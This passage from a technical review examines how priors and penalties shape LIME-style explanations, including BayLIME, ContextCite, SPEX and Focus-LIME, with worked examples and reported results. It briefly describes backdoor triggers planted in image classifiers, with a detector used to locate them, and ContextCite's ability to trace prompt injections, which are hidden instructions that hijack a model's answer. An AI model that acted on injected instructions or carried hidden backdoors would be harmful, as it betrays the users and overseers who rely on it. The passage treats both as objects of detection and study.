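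A more cautious approach is to put a prior only on what the data can determine. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) does this for economic models of choice and reports a posterior for the whole set of values consistent with the data. Here, that would mean a prior on $2a + b$ alone. After one precise record, the analyst would report that the sum is close to 2 and that any division of it between A and B is still possible. An applicant could not use that report to decide whether to change A or B.

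## Where priors come from and how they performed

An applicant deciding whether to change A or B needs more than the sum $2a + b$, so the analyst has to find a prior and justify it. Zhao and colleagues tried three sources of priors with BayLIME: earlier explanations of similar instances, a different explanation tool, and a program that looks for signs of tampering in a neural network. Researchers who explain language models' answers usually start from the more general assumption that only a few parts of the input matter. Some also use a second language model to guess which parts matter.

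### Earlier explanations of similar instances

If debt lowered the score by about 0.3 for each of fifty similar applicants, an analyst can reasonably expect an effect of about −0.3 for the next one. Zhao and colleagues turned this expectation into a prior by setting each attribution's prior mean to its average in earlier LIME explanations and the prior strength $\lambda$ to the number of similar instances. They admit they have no rigorous rule for deciding which instances are similar. The count also ignores how many queries each explanation used, so one from 50 queries adds as much to $\lambda$ as one from 5,000.

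Their first test measured consistency on a dataset of Boston house prices. Each method explained the same prediction 200 times with fresh random queries, and a statistic called Kendall's W measured how well the 200 rankings of the features agreed. For $k$ rankings of $m$ features,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{j=1}^{m}(R_j - \bar R)^2}{k^2(m^3 - m)},$$

where $R_j$ is the sum of feature $j$'s ranks and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums. Identical rankings give 1, and rankings with no overall agreement give 0. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with three explanations of four features, in which the top two features never move and the bottom two swap places once. The rank sums are 3, 6, 11 and 10, so W is 0.91. But the two features that swapped had attributions of about 0.01, against 0.2 for the top feature, and hardly anyone would mind the swap. They therefore added a second measure that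 gives more weight to changes in the rank of important features. It comes to only about 0.005 in this example, where 0 is perfect consistency.

LIME's rankings agreed poorly below about 200 queries, but agreement improved quickly after that. BayLIME with its non-informative prior was indistinguishable from LIME, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to both methods using only the random queries. This result is also consistent with the algebra. If the altered features vary independently, a prior centred on zero with equal variances shrinks every attribution by roughly the same proportion, which leaves their order unchanged.

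Priors built from earlier explanations made the rankings more consistent, and how much depended on the ratio $\lambda/\alpha$. Two settings with a ratio of 20 gave nearly the same results, and a ratio of 200 gave more consistent rankings. With one standardised feature and 100 queries at full weight, a ratio of 20 leaves 100/120, or 83%, of the random error in the data estimate, while a ratio of 200 leaves a third. In some settings, consistency fell and then rose as the number of queries increased, because the prior, which is the same in every run, dominates when queries are few, and the data estimate becomes stable only when there are many.

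The second test measured how sensitive the explanations were to kernel width. Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of widths from a plausible range, explained the same prediction at both widths with about 1,000 queries each, and divided the distance between the two explanations by the difference between the widths. The median ratio was similar for LIME and non-informative BayLIME, and clearly lower for BayLIME with an informative prior.

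Neither result is evidence that the explanations were right. A program that ignored the black-box model and always printed the prior centre would score a perfect 1 on Kendall's W, and its output would not change with the kernel width. DLIME, which replaces LIME's random queries with a deterministic procedure, also removes the variation between runs, and it needs no prior. The experiment used the same prior centre in all 200 runs, although that centre came from LIME explanations that were partly random. An analyst who repeated the whole procedure, including those earlier explanations, would start from a somewhat different centre, and the reported consistency leaves out this variation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make BayLIME "consistently and robustly bad".

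### Grad-CAM and a backdoor detector

To find out whether a prior improves fidelity, Zhao and colleagues took one from Grad-CAM, which computes a heatmap of an image from a network's gradients and its last convolutional layer. This gives the analyst information that queries alone do not, but it requires access to the network's internals. They averaged the heatmap within each superpixel and rescaled the averages to the size of surrogate coefficients, which gave the prior centre. For the prior strength they used

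$$\lambda = d\,\frac{\sqrt{l\,w}}{\sqrt{i\,j}},$$

where the image has $i \times j$ pixels and the last convolutional layer holds $d$ feature maps of size $l \times w$. The formula counts each feature map as one altered image and discounts it for its coarse resolution. For Inception V3, with 2,048 maps of 8 × 8 and images of 299 × 299, it gives 54.8.

The analogy between a feature map and an altered image is loose, and the formula does not depend on how accurate the heatmap is. Grad-CAM performed noticeably worse on ResNet-50 than on the other two networks in the experiment, yet the formula gives ResNet-50's heatmaps a strength of 64, more than it gives Inception V3's.

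Zhao and colleagues measured fidelity with two tests. *Deletion* removes the most important superpixels first and measures how fast the probability of the predicted label falls, while *insertion* adds them first and measures how fast it rises. They ran both tests on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs for each number of queries, from 50 to 500. BayLIME did better than LIME, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM between about 100 and 400 queries. Grad-CAM on its own did best only with extremely few queries, fewer than the number of superpixels, and the gap between LIME and BayLIME closed as queries increased.

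This is better evidence for a prior than the consistency results, because a prior that was merely stable would not raise these scores. Comparing BayLIME with LIME is also fairer than comparing it with Grad-CAM. Removing superpixels resembles the way LIME alters images, and Han and colleagues found that each method does best on tests that resemble its own neighbourhood. LIME and BayLIME share this advantage over Grad-CAM.

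In the other fidelity experiment, the correct explanation was known. A *backdoor* is a fault that an attacker plants in a network so that a small pattern, the *trigger*, makes the network output a label the attacker chose. When the trigger causes a misclassification, a good explanation should highlight the trigger. Zhao and colleagues used two networks that classify traffic signs, with backdoors planted by two attacks called BadNet and TrojanAttack. The prior came from Neural Cleanse, a detector that reconstructs a likely trigger from the network itself. Because the detector looks for the smallest possible trigger and may slightly miss the real one, they blurred the reconstruction over the surrounding area. They set $\lambda$ to the number of classes.

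The table shows averages over 500 images. *Overlap* is the area shared by the highlighted region and the trigger, divided by the area they cover together, so higher is better. *Distance* is the average distance from the highlighted patches to the trigger, as a fraction of the image's diagonal, so lower is better.

| Attack and measure | Detector alone | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, overlap | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
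| TrojanAttack, overlap | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| BadNet, distance | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack, distance | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

The gains in overlap are small, at 0.021 and 0.038, or about 5% and 6% of LIME's scores. If the highlighted region and the trigger are the same size, the increase from 0.385 to 0.406 means that the explanation covers about 58% of the trigger instead of 56%. For TrojanAttack, coverage rises from about 75% to 78%. Zhao and colleagues give no measure of spread for these averages. The improvement in distance is proportionally larger, but the detector alone did better on that measure than the detector combined with LIME.

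For BadNet, the detector's guess missed the trigger completely but still improved the explanation slightly, presumably because it was close by and the blurring spread its influence. An inexact prior can help if the analyst has allowed for the kind of error it contains.

### Assuming that few parts of a prompt matter

When a language model is given a long document and a question, *context attribution* tries to identify which parts of the document led to the answer. The analyst removes different parts to create altered prompts, called *ablations*, measures how likely the model is to give the same answer to each, and fits a surrogate to the results, much as LIME does with superpixels. Each ablation requires another run of the model, and a document may have hundreds of sentences. *RoPE-LIME* (2026), a variant of LIME for language models, notes that the common rule of thumb of about ten queries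 per feature soon becomes impractical.

In one example, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used 32 ablations to explain an answer about the weather in Antarctica, based on a document of 98 sentences. With no penalty, the attributions could have changed in at least 66 independent directions without affecting the fit. The paper used the lasso, which corresponds to a prior that peaks sharply at zero. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the surrogate predicted the model's behaviour on other random ablations well.

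A smaller case shows how so few queries can be enough. Suppose a document has eight sentences, numbered 0 to 7, and the output is 1 for the whole document and 0 for an empty one. Query 1 keeps sentences 4, 5, 6 and 7, query 2 keeps 2, 3, 6 and 7, and query 3 keeps 1, 3, 5 and 7. If only one sentence matters, the three outputs spell out its number in binary. Three queries do the work of eight, but only on the assumption that a single sentence is responsible:

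| Sentences responsible | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 6 equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 5 equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All eight equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last four rows are indistinguishable. The lasso doesn't separate them either, because the attributions in each row add up to 1 and so incur the same penalty.

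With more queries, the same approach works for several relevant sentences. In *compressed sensing*, the theory of recovering sparse signals, about $k\log(n/k)$ suitable measurements are enough to find $k$ non-zero values among $n$. The best-known versions use dense random measurements. *STRIDE* (2026), which attributes predictions to training examples, reproduces a proof that simple patterns of keeping and removing items can achieve the same bound if the patterns overlap little enough. For ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a similar bound of order $k\log d$ for $d$ sentences. The bound applies because the analyst chooses the ablations and can keep or remove each sentence independently with probability one half.

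Removing sentences independently helps because other sentences rarely share nearly the same pattern of presence and absence as the one that matters. With 32 ablations, the chance that a given other sentence matches it in at least 26 of them is about 0.00027. Across the 97 other sentences in the Antarctica example, the chance of at least one such near-match is under 3%. This advantage is lost in real records whose features are correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), an analysis of feature rankings under correlation, the lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group and sets the rest to zero, and tie-breaking determines which one it keeps.

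### How well sparsity worked

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first checked the assumption that few sentences are relevant. They removed sentences one at a time and called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement in the answer by a factor of two or more. On news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles, few sentences were relevant, even in long documents. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also gives this sparsity as the reason for using the lasso with fewer ablations than sources.

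They also fitted surrogates to the same kind of data with and without the lasso penalty and compared their errors on held-out ablations. The surrogates with the penalty needed far fewer ablations to reach a low error. Only the penalty differed, so this is a fairly clean test of the prior, at least for documents like these.

In the main comparison, ContextCite explained answers by two small language models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One measure was the drop in the answer's log-probability after removing the highest-ranked sentences. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random ablations. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out attribution, and more ablations often improved it further. Thirty-two is small relative to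 the length of the documents in one dataset, which averaged 166 sentences and reached 872. An explanation still takes 32 times as much computation as the answer, although the ablations can run in parallel.

ContextCite did especially well at finding *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in a document to hijack the answer. It ranked the hidden instruction first in more than 95% of cases. This situation suits a sparse prior best because a successful injection makes one sentence override everything else. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation instead of the inserted text. The attribution was correct, because the model refused even without the inserted text.

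A surrogate can score well on random ablations without being a good *local* explanation. When each of 98 sentences has an even chance of removal, nearly every ablation removes between 34 and 64 of them. The surrogate therefore describes how the model behaves when about half the document is missing, which is why Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it global. Even so, they found that it identified influential sentences better than a KernelSHAP version of the same fit, particularly with few ablations.

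A sparse surrogate can also miss influence that passes through earlier text. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so removing the birth date from the document may barely affect the second sentence. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study of attribution in long conversations, applied ContextCite with 64 ablations to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, and describes the fit as "underdetermined by construction". With answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ContextCite found 41.6% of the correct sources when applied once and 85.7% when applied recursively to trace a chain of influence. Much of the shortfall from applying it once therefore came from measuring only direct influence, which a better penalty would not have fixed.

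### Finding interactions

A linear surrogate cannot represent how parts of an input work in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a film review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose the sentiment score is 0 with neither "never" nor "fails", −1 with either word alone, and 1 with both. The linear surrogate that best fits all four combinations gives each word an attribution of +0.5, although either word alone lowers the score. An exact description gives each word −1 and adds an *interaction* of +3 for the pair.

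Allowing interactions makes the shortage of data far worse. A prompt with 100 parts has about 79 million combinations of up to five parts, each with its own unknown coefficient. SPEX assumes that only a small number of them are large. It writes the output as

$$f(m) = \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap R_m|}\,F(S),$$

where $R_m$ is the set of parts that ablation $m$ removes and $F(S)$ is the coefficient for the combination $S$. A coefficient counts positively when the ablation removes an even number of the parts in $S$, and negatively when it removes an odd number.

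SPEX chooses the ablations so that the coefficients fall into groups whose totals the analyst can compute. Because most coefficients are close to zero, many totals contain just one large coefficient. To identify it, SPEX repeats the ablations with a certain set of parts switched from kept to removed or the reverse. The coefficient changes sign if its combination contains an odd number of the switched parts. The pattern of signs over several repetitions identifies the combination, much as the three outputs identified sentence 6. An error-correcting code, like those that protect messages on a noisy line, determines which parts to switch, so SPEX can still identify the combination when a few signs are wrong. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found and looks for more.

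The number of queries is about $C\,2^b\,t\log n$ for $n$ parts. In the experiments, $C$ was 3, $b$ was 8 and $t$, which limits how many parts an interaction can contain, was 5. Going from 100 to 1,000 parts multiplies the number of queries by only 1.5, but it is already high for 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 20,000.

Kang and colleagues measured fidelity by $R^2$ on 10,000 new ablations per prompt. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On long inputs, SPEX improved on methods without interactions by up to 20%. Human annotators had also marked the sentences necessary for answering a question, and SPEX recovered more of these than other interaction methods did. In one 128-sentence document, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

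ProxySPEX reduces the computation about tenfold by also assuming that interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that if three parts matter as a group, smaller groups among them probably matter too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks. When they dropped one part from each of the largest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting combinations were also among the largest. However, they had found those interactions with SPEX, which assumes sparsity, so the check depends on that assumption.

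ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of decision trees to the ablations, extracts the interactions from the trees and keeps the largest. In two tasks, about 200 interactions were enough to match the fidelity of the fitted trees. ProxySPEX was on average 15–25% more faithful than the lasso, and it kept improving with more queries after the lasso had levelled off. At the budgets in this comparison, SPEX was competitive with the lasso only when queries were relatively plentiful. Even ProxySPEX used between about 1,300 and 5,300 queries for an input with 100 parts, compared with 32 for ContextCite.

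The extra assumption can fail too. Suppose an answer changes only when exactly one of two sentences is present. Averaged over all four combinations, neither sentence has any effect, so a decision tree built by choosing the best single split has no basis for splitting on either. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees do badly when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical.

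### When many parts matter

The bound of $k\log d$ queries grows in proportion to $k$, the number of relevant parts. For 98 sentences, ignoring the constant and using natural logarithms, it comes to about 9 queries when two sentences matter and about 92 when twenty do, which is close to the 98 needed to remove each sentence once. Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail without sparse structure. ContextCite's attributions also predicted ablations less well when the parts were individual words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this is because an answer may depend on many words at once, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

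Repetition causes a different problem. If five sentences state the same fact and any one is enough for the answer, removing one changes nothing. Under random ablations, the best linear surrogate gives each copy only 1/16 of the fact's full effect, because a copy makes a difference only when the other four are absent. The lasso then shrinks these small attributions further, possibly to zero. The one-at-a-time check for sparsity also counts all five as irrelevant, so it can make a document look sparser than it is. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear surrogates to fail here and recommend testing each one on a few ablations held out from the fit.

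Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, avoid sparsity altogether. Their target is the output after removing each token (a word or piece of a word) on its own. They let each token fade out gradually and expand the output as a Taylor series, in which the first-order terms are the tokens' separate effects and the higher-order terms also include their interactions. The assumption, called *stability*, is that the combined size of the terms shrinks rapidly with their order and does not grow with the length of the prompt:

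$$\left\|T^{(r)}\right\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 1,$$

where $T^{(r)}$ collects all the terms of order $r$ and $\alpha(B)$ is a bound that does not depend on $r$.

A single gradient computation gives all the first-order terms exactly, even if thousands of tokens each have a small effect. The method needs random combinations of tokens only to estimate the remaining terms. With 99% probability, every estimate is accurate to within a multiple of $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ model runs, regardless of prompt length. Halving the permitted error requires slightly more than twice as many runs. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better.

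The method requires access to the model's internals because it uses gradients and higher derivatives. Stability also depends on how the analyst fades a token, and some ways of fading violate it. Liaw and colleagues found their own way of fading tokens compatible with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on a small retrieval task. The method also does not solve the problem of repetition. Removing one of five identical statements has zero effect, so an accurate estimate will be close to zero for all five.

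### Language models as a source of priors

Another way to handle a long document is to use a smaller, cheaper language model, the *proxy*, to narrow the search. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this to find the individual words behind yes-or-no answers about legal contracts and scientific papers. The proxy first answers the question on altered versions of the document. LIME scores the paragraphs by their effect on the proxy's output, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits them into sentences and repeats the process until little text remains. The analyst then queries the model being explained, altering only words in the selected text.

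In Bayesian terms, the selection is a very strong prior. Text outside the selection stays fixed and cannot receive an attribution, so if the proxy fails to select the decisive clause, further queries cannot correct the error.

Liu and colleagues measured fidelity by how much the answer changed as they deleted the highest-ranked words. Ordinary LIME had 1,000 queries per document, and an explanation of the proxy alone had 10,000:

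| Explained model and documents | LIME | Proxy alone | Focus-LIME, proxy selects | Focus-LIME, explained model selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, contracts | 0 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.489 |
| GPT-4o, papers | 0 | 0 | 0.287 | 0.291 |
| DeepSeek V3, contracts | 0 | 0 | 0.524 | 0.535 |
| DeepSeek V3, papers | 0 | 0 | 0.287 | 0.273 |

The proxy here is Qwen3-30B-A3B. Nearly all the gain came from narrowing the search, and which model narrowed it made little difference. This suggests that the proxy is useful as a source of priors, but not as a replacement for the model being explained, since explanations of the proxy alone scored zero. The choice of proxy may matter more elsewhere. *AttriBoT* (2024), a study of faster ways to estimate the effect of removing each source, found that smaller proxies gave less faithful attributions.

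Focus-LIME uses the proxy's behaviour on altered documents. An analyst could instead show a language model four loan applications with their scores and ask it to write the explanation, or ask it beforehand which features are likely to matter. But the language model has learned from its training text why lenders usually refuse people, so it could give debt as the reason without using the scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between text that *supports* a statement and text that *caused* the model to make it. Methods that train or prompt a language model to cite its sources usually look for supporting text. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence caused the error but does not support it, so a search for support may find nothing. Kang and colleagues likewise warn that a language model's account of its own answer is also model output, with the same limitations.

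Two controls would show how much of a written explanation comes from the examples. One withholds the scores, and the other replaces them with scores from a rule that contradicts common expectations, such as one that rewards high debt. If the explanation stays the same in both cases, it came from the writer model's prior.

The second control is fair only if it includes enough examples. Suppose the writer model starts with odds of 20 to 1 that debt rather than postcode drives the score, and each example favours postcode by 3 to 1. By Bayes' rule, debt should still lead by 20 to 9 after two examples, and postcode should lead by 27 to 20 after three. A writer model that still gives debt as the explanation after two examples has made no error, although its answer rests mostly on its prior.

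A deletion test like Liu and colleagues' cannot replace these controls. If debt does drive the score, an explanation that cites debt will pass even if the writer model did not use the examples. That becomes a problem when the black-box model behaves unexpectedly, like the document classifier that used identification codes as a shortcut. A writer model that relies on its prior is likely to miss such a shortcut, and four examples may be too few to correct it.

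## How the choice of prior changes the explanation

In the two-feature example, the single nearby instance establishes that $2a + b = 2$ and leaves the rest to the prior. To see how much each property of the prior matters, we can change one at a time and keep the fit exact. For a Gaussian prior with centre $\mu_0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the posterior mean is

$$\mu = \mu_0 + \frac{\Sigma x}{x^{\top}\Sigma x}\,\bigl(y - x^{\top}\mu_0\bigr),$$

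where $x$ holds the instance's differences in A and B, here 2 and 1, and $y$ is the output change, here 2. The bracket is the part of the output change that the prior centre fails to predict, and the fraction divides that part between A and B.

| Prior | Attributions $(a, b)$ | Output change due to A | Output change due to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, centre (0, 0), equal variances | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
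| Centre moved to (0, 1) | (0.4, 1.2) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Variance of $b$ four times that of $a$ | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of −0.8 between $a$ and $b$ | (1.33, −0.67) | 2.67 | −0.67 |
| Laplace, reporting the mode | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |

All five explanations fit the instance perfectly.

### Centre

An analyst who moves the prior's centre to (0, 1) expects B to raise the output by 1 per unit and A to have no effect. These values account for half of the observed change. The formula divides the other half in the same proportions as before, which adds (0.4, 0.2) to the centre and gives (0.4, 1.2). A's attribution was twice B's under the first prior and is a third of B's under the second.

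A smaller move is enough to reverse the ranking. With the centre at $(0, m)$, the two attributions are equal when $m$ is 1/3, and B ranks first for any larger $m$. Moving the centre to (1, 0.5) does not change either attribution. The data determine the answer along the direction (2, 1) but have no effect along the null direction, so only the centre's position along the null direction affects the answer.

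### Scale and units

A prior variance represents how large the analyst thinks an attribution could be. If $b$ has four times the variance of $a$, the answer becomes (0.5, 1). With independent attributions and a prior centred at zero, changing the variances can produce any split from (1, 0) to (0, 2), but it can't make either attribution negative. A correlation between the attributions can make one negative. For example, if the analyst expects $a$ and $b$ to have opposite signs, with a correlation of −0.8, B lowers the output.

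A change of units can quadruple a prior variance without the analyst noticing. If B's unit is half as large, the instance differs by 2 in each feature. An unchanged ridge penalty then gives each feature an attribution of 0.5 per unit, so the output change splits into 1 and 1 instead of 1.6 and 0.4, even though the black-box model and the applicant are the same. More realistically, a lender might record time in the current job in months instead of years. A difference of 1 in B then becomes 12, and ridge regression attributes 1.95 of the output change to B and 0.05 to A.

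The lasso reacts more abruptly to a change of units. In the original units, it gives the whole effect to A. If B's unit is halved, every non-negative split of the effect between A and B has the same penalty. If B's unit is even slightly smaller than that, the lasso gives the whole effect to B.

By default, LIME's software for tabular data sorts values into bins, so the explanation depends on the bin boundaries instead of the units. Ridge regression splits the output change equally between A and B if both have moved to another bin, but attributes all of it to A if B's change of 1 leaves B in the same bin.

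### Shape and correlated features

Gaussian and Laplace priors differ most when features move together. Suppose A and B always rise by the same amount, and a rise of 1 in both raises the output by 2. A Gaussian prior centred at zero (ridge) gives attributions of (1, 1). Under a Laplace prior (lasso), every non-negative split is equally probable, so small differences in how the features move decide the result. The lasso attributes the whole effect to B if B rises by 1.01 whenever A rises by 1, and to A if B rises by only 0.99. The ridge attributions change by about 1% in either case.

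Part of this behaviour comes from reporting the mode. When A and B rise equally, the mean of the Laplace posterior is (1, 1), the same as the Gaussian answer.

The prior's shape can also change how correlated features rank against others. Suppose five features always move together and jointly raise the output by 2, while a sixth moves separately and raises it by 1. A weak ridge penalty gives each of the five 0.4, so the sixth ranks first. The lasso gives one of the five the full 2, so that feature ranks first instead.

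### Strength

When the fit is exact, strengthening a Gaussian prior in every direction doesn't change the attributions, but it does change how confident the analyst is. Consider two analysts who have the same single record and use prior variances of 1. The first centres the prior at (0, 0) and gets a probability of about 62% that A has the larger attribution, while the second centres it at (0, 1) and gets about 28%. Neither should be sure of the ranking. If both reduce the variances to 0.01, the first becomes 99.9% sure that A's attribution is larger, and the second becomes practically certain that B's is.

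Once the surrogate is allowed to miss the data, strength changes the attributions too, even when the data identify them. Add a second record at (0, 1) with an output change of 1, so that the exact answer is (0.5, 1). A ridge penalty of strength $r$ then gives

$$a = \frac{2 + 4r}{r^2 + 6r + 4}, \qquad b = \frac{4 + 3r}{r^2 + 6r + 4}.$$

The attributions are equal at $r = 2$. At $r = 3$ they are (0.45, 0.42), and A has overtaken B.

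### When small kernel weights let the penalty dominate

Narrowing the kernel has the same effect as strengthening the penalty. For example, giving both of those records a weight of 0.1 changes the attributions as much as making the penalty ten times stronger.

Tan and colleagues built GLIME, their modified version of LIME, around this observation. In an image with 20 superpixels, a typical random sample has about half of them greyed out. At a kernel width of 0.25, their formula gives such a sample a weight of about $10^{-70}$. With 1,000 samples, there is a 98% chance that every one has at least two superpixels greyed out, in which case no weight exceeds about $10^{-14}$. The average weighted error in such a set is tens of millions of times smaller than its expected value, so a penalty of strength 1 far outweighs it.

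The experiments supported this analysis. At widths of 0.25 and 0.5, with 2,048 samples per photograph, LIME's surrogates explained almost none of the variation in the network's output. For one photograph, two runs with 16,384 samples each still selected mostly different superpixels as important.

Removing the penalty made LIME only slightly more consistent. Removing the kernel weights helped more at narrow widths, so the penalty was only part of the problem. A very narrow kernel discards nearly all the data, leaving too little to produce stable attributions without a penalty. At a width of 5, where a typical image with 40 superpixels has a weight of about 0.45, removing either the penalty or the weights made little difference.

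Tan and colleagues also argue that building the kernel into the sampling makes the estimates converge exponentially faster, based on a comparison of upper bounds on the number of samples each method needs. At the default width, the bound for the faster method contains a factor of $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$, although a few hundred samples gave stable results in practice. We can learn little about the real difference between the methods from bounds this loose, so the experiments are better evidence.

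How far the diagnosis applies depends on how distance is defined. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the software's default for images as cosine distance, which never exceeds 1. Under that default, greying out half the superpixels gives a weight of about 0.50. Tan and colleagues instead use Euclidean distance, citing a recommendation in the original LIME paper. Garreau and Mardaoui's kernel also has an extra factor of two, but with Euclidean distance it would still give a weight of only about $10^{-35}$, so the disagreement comes from the choice of distance.

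With cosine distance, 1,000 samples and 20 superpixels, the data on each superpixel outweigh a penalty of 1 by roughly 125 to 1, so the penalty shrinks the attributions by less than 1%. Garreau and Mardaoui treat it as negligible. GLIME's diagnosis is right for LIME with Euclidean distance and a narrow kernel, but it does not apply to the image software at its default settings.

Results for other kinds of data are similar. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the default penalty of 1 made no visible difference with 5,000 samples and a wide kernel, while a penalty of 1,000 clearly shrank the attributions. They warn that the penalty begins to matter with narrower kernels. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports the same default penalty for text and describes the default kernel width of 0.25 as unsatisfactory in many respects, partly because other widths can give different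 attributions.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that, for a linear model and LIME without bins, the influence of the penalty vanishes as the number of samples grows, because the software does not increase the penalty with the sample size. But if the weights are tiny, this can take too many samples to be practical. Under Tan and colleagues' formula, with 20 superpixels, it would take about nine trillion samples for the data that distinguish one superpixel from another to match a penalty of 1.

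Analysts can have good reasons to narrow the kernel. In a simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, narrower kernels more clearly recovered how one feature's effect depended on another. But narrowing the kernel to make an explanation more local also gives the penalty more influence over it.

A default penalty is an unstated prior, even when it is weak. Garreau and Mardaoui argue that the penalty is negligible, but they assume far more samples than superpixels. With 50 queries and 61 unknowns, the data leave the surrogate undetermined in at least 11 directions. A penalty of one millionth would still determine the surrogate in those directions, while barely affecting it in the rest.

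### Why consistent answers can be wrong

A strong prior makes repeated explanations agree whether or not the prior is right. In the earlier one-feature example, the data had a weight of 20 and the prior centre was 0.8. Suppose the true attribution is 0.2 and the estimate from the data varies between runs with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. The table compares this prior with one centred on the true attribution.

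| Prior strength $\lambda$ | Standard deviation between runs | Average answer, centre at 0.8 | Average answer, centre at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 180 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.20 |

The standard deviation is the same for both centres because the prior centre does not vary between runs, so measuring consistency cannot distinguish the good prior from the bad one. At a strength of 180, an analyst with the wrong centre would get almost identical answers every time, all near 0.74.

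Other measures of consistency share this limitation. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, and a second score that compares the explanations of neighbouring instances. A program that always printed the same non-zero attributions would score a perfect 1 on both, as it would on Kendall's W. The paper measures fidelity separately, by $R^2$, and Knab and colleagues also treat consistency and fidelity as separate problems.

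Human ratings have a related weakness. Tan and colleagues asked ten people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition. GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. Explanations score higher on this question when they agree with what the raters already believed about the picture, which is the raters' own prior. For incorrect predictions, the raters judged how much the explanations helped them understand the error, and the gap was wider, with GLIME at 3.42 and LIME at 2.33. But ratings of how helpful an explanation is to a reader still don't measure the network.

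### Is a prior evidence?

Zhao and colleagues anticipate the objection that a bad prior makes BayLIME's answers reliably bad. They reply that analysts can never be certain whether a prior is good, and that "the prior is simply a piece of evidence". They consider it unwise to discard evidence without a sound reason, but say that a prior that has proved untrustworthy should be left out, like any other bad data. They also call it cheating to choose a prior because its explanations look good to users.

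The one-feature example shows when the reply holds. If the prior centre is a distance $\delta$ from the truth, combining it with the data gives a smaller average squared error than the data alone when

$$\delta^2 < \frac{1}{D} + \frac{2}{\lambda},$$

where $D$ is what the data are worth. With $D = \lambda = 20$, the centre has to be within about 0.39 of the true attribution. The centre at 0.8 is 0.6 away, so it does harm. With a tenth of the data, the limit rises to about 0.77 and the same prior helps. Sparse data therefore make an imperfect prior more worthwhile, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, provided that its strength is not exaggerated.

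The backdoor experiment is only a partial test. The BadNet prior missed the trigger's exact position but pointed to the right area, and it still helped slightly. The experiment did not include the harder test of a prior that confidently pointed to the opposite corner of the image.

The reply also depends on noticing when evidence is untrustworthy, which may not be possible with sparse data. Suppose one analyst centres the prior on (1, 0) and another centres it on (0, 2). Both centres predict an output change of 2 at (2, 1), so the observed data give no reason to doubt either prior.

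A prior gains little support from agreeing with other explanations if they have the same source. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that several indicators may agree because they share a bias or a measurement convention. For example, if a prior is built from fifty earlier LIME explanations that used the same kernel and penalty, any distortion from those settings would appear in all fifty and then in the prior.

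Finally, the reply defends priors that come from observing the model, such as a detector's output or a heatmap. A default ridge penalty isn't based on any observation. For convenience, it assumes that every attribution is probably near zero, with the same variance in whatever units the data file uses.

### How priors affect credible intervals

A credible interval is *calibrated* if 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. A wrong prior can ruin calibration as well as the estimate. In the one-feature example with the prior centred at 0.8, the 95% interval contains the true value of 0.2 in about 54% of runs at a strength of 20 and in practically none at a strength of 180. With the correct centre, it contains the true value in more than 99% of runs at both strengths, so the intervals are wider than necessary.

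Slack and colleagues measured calibration for BayesLIME with 100 perturbations per explanation. They did not know the true attributions, so they used estimates from 10,000 perturbations instead. With the default priors, the 95% intervals contained these estimates between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time across two tabular datasets and eleven image classes.

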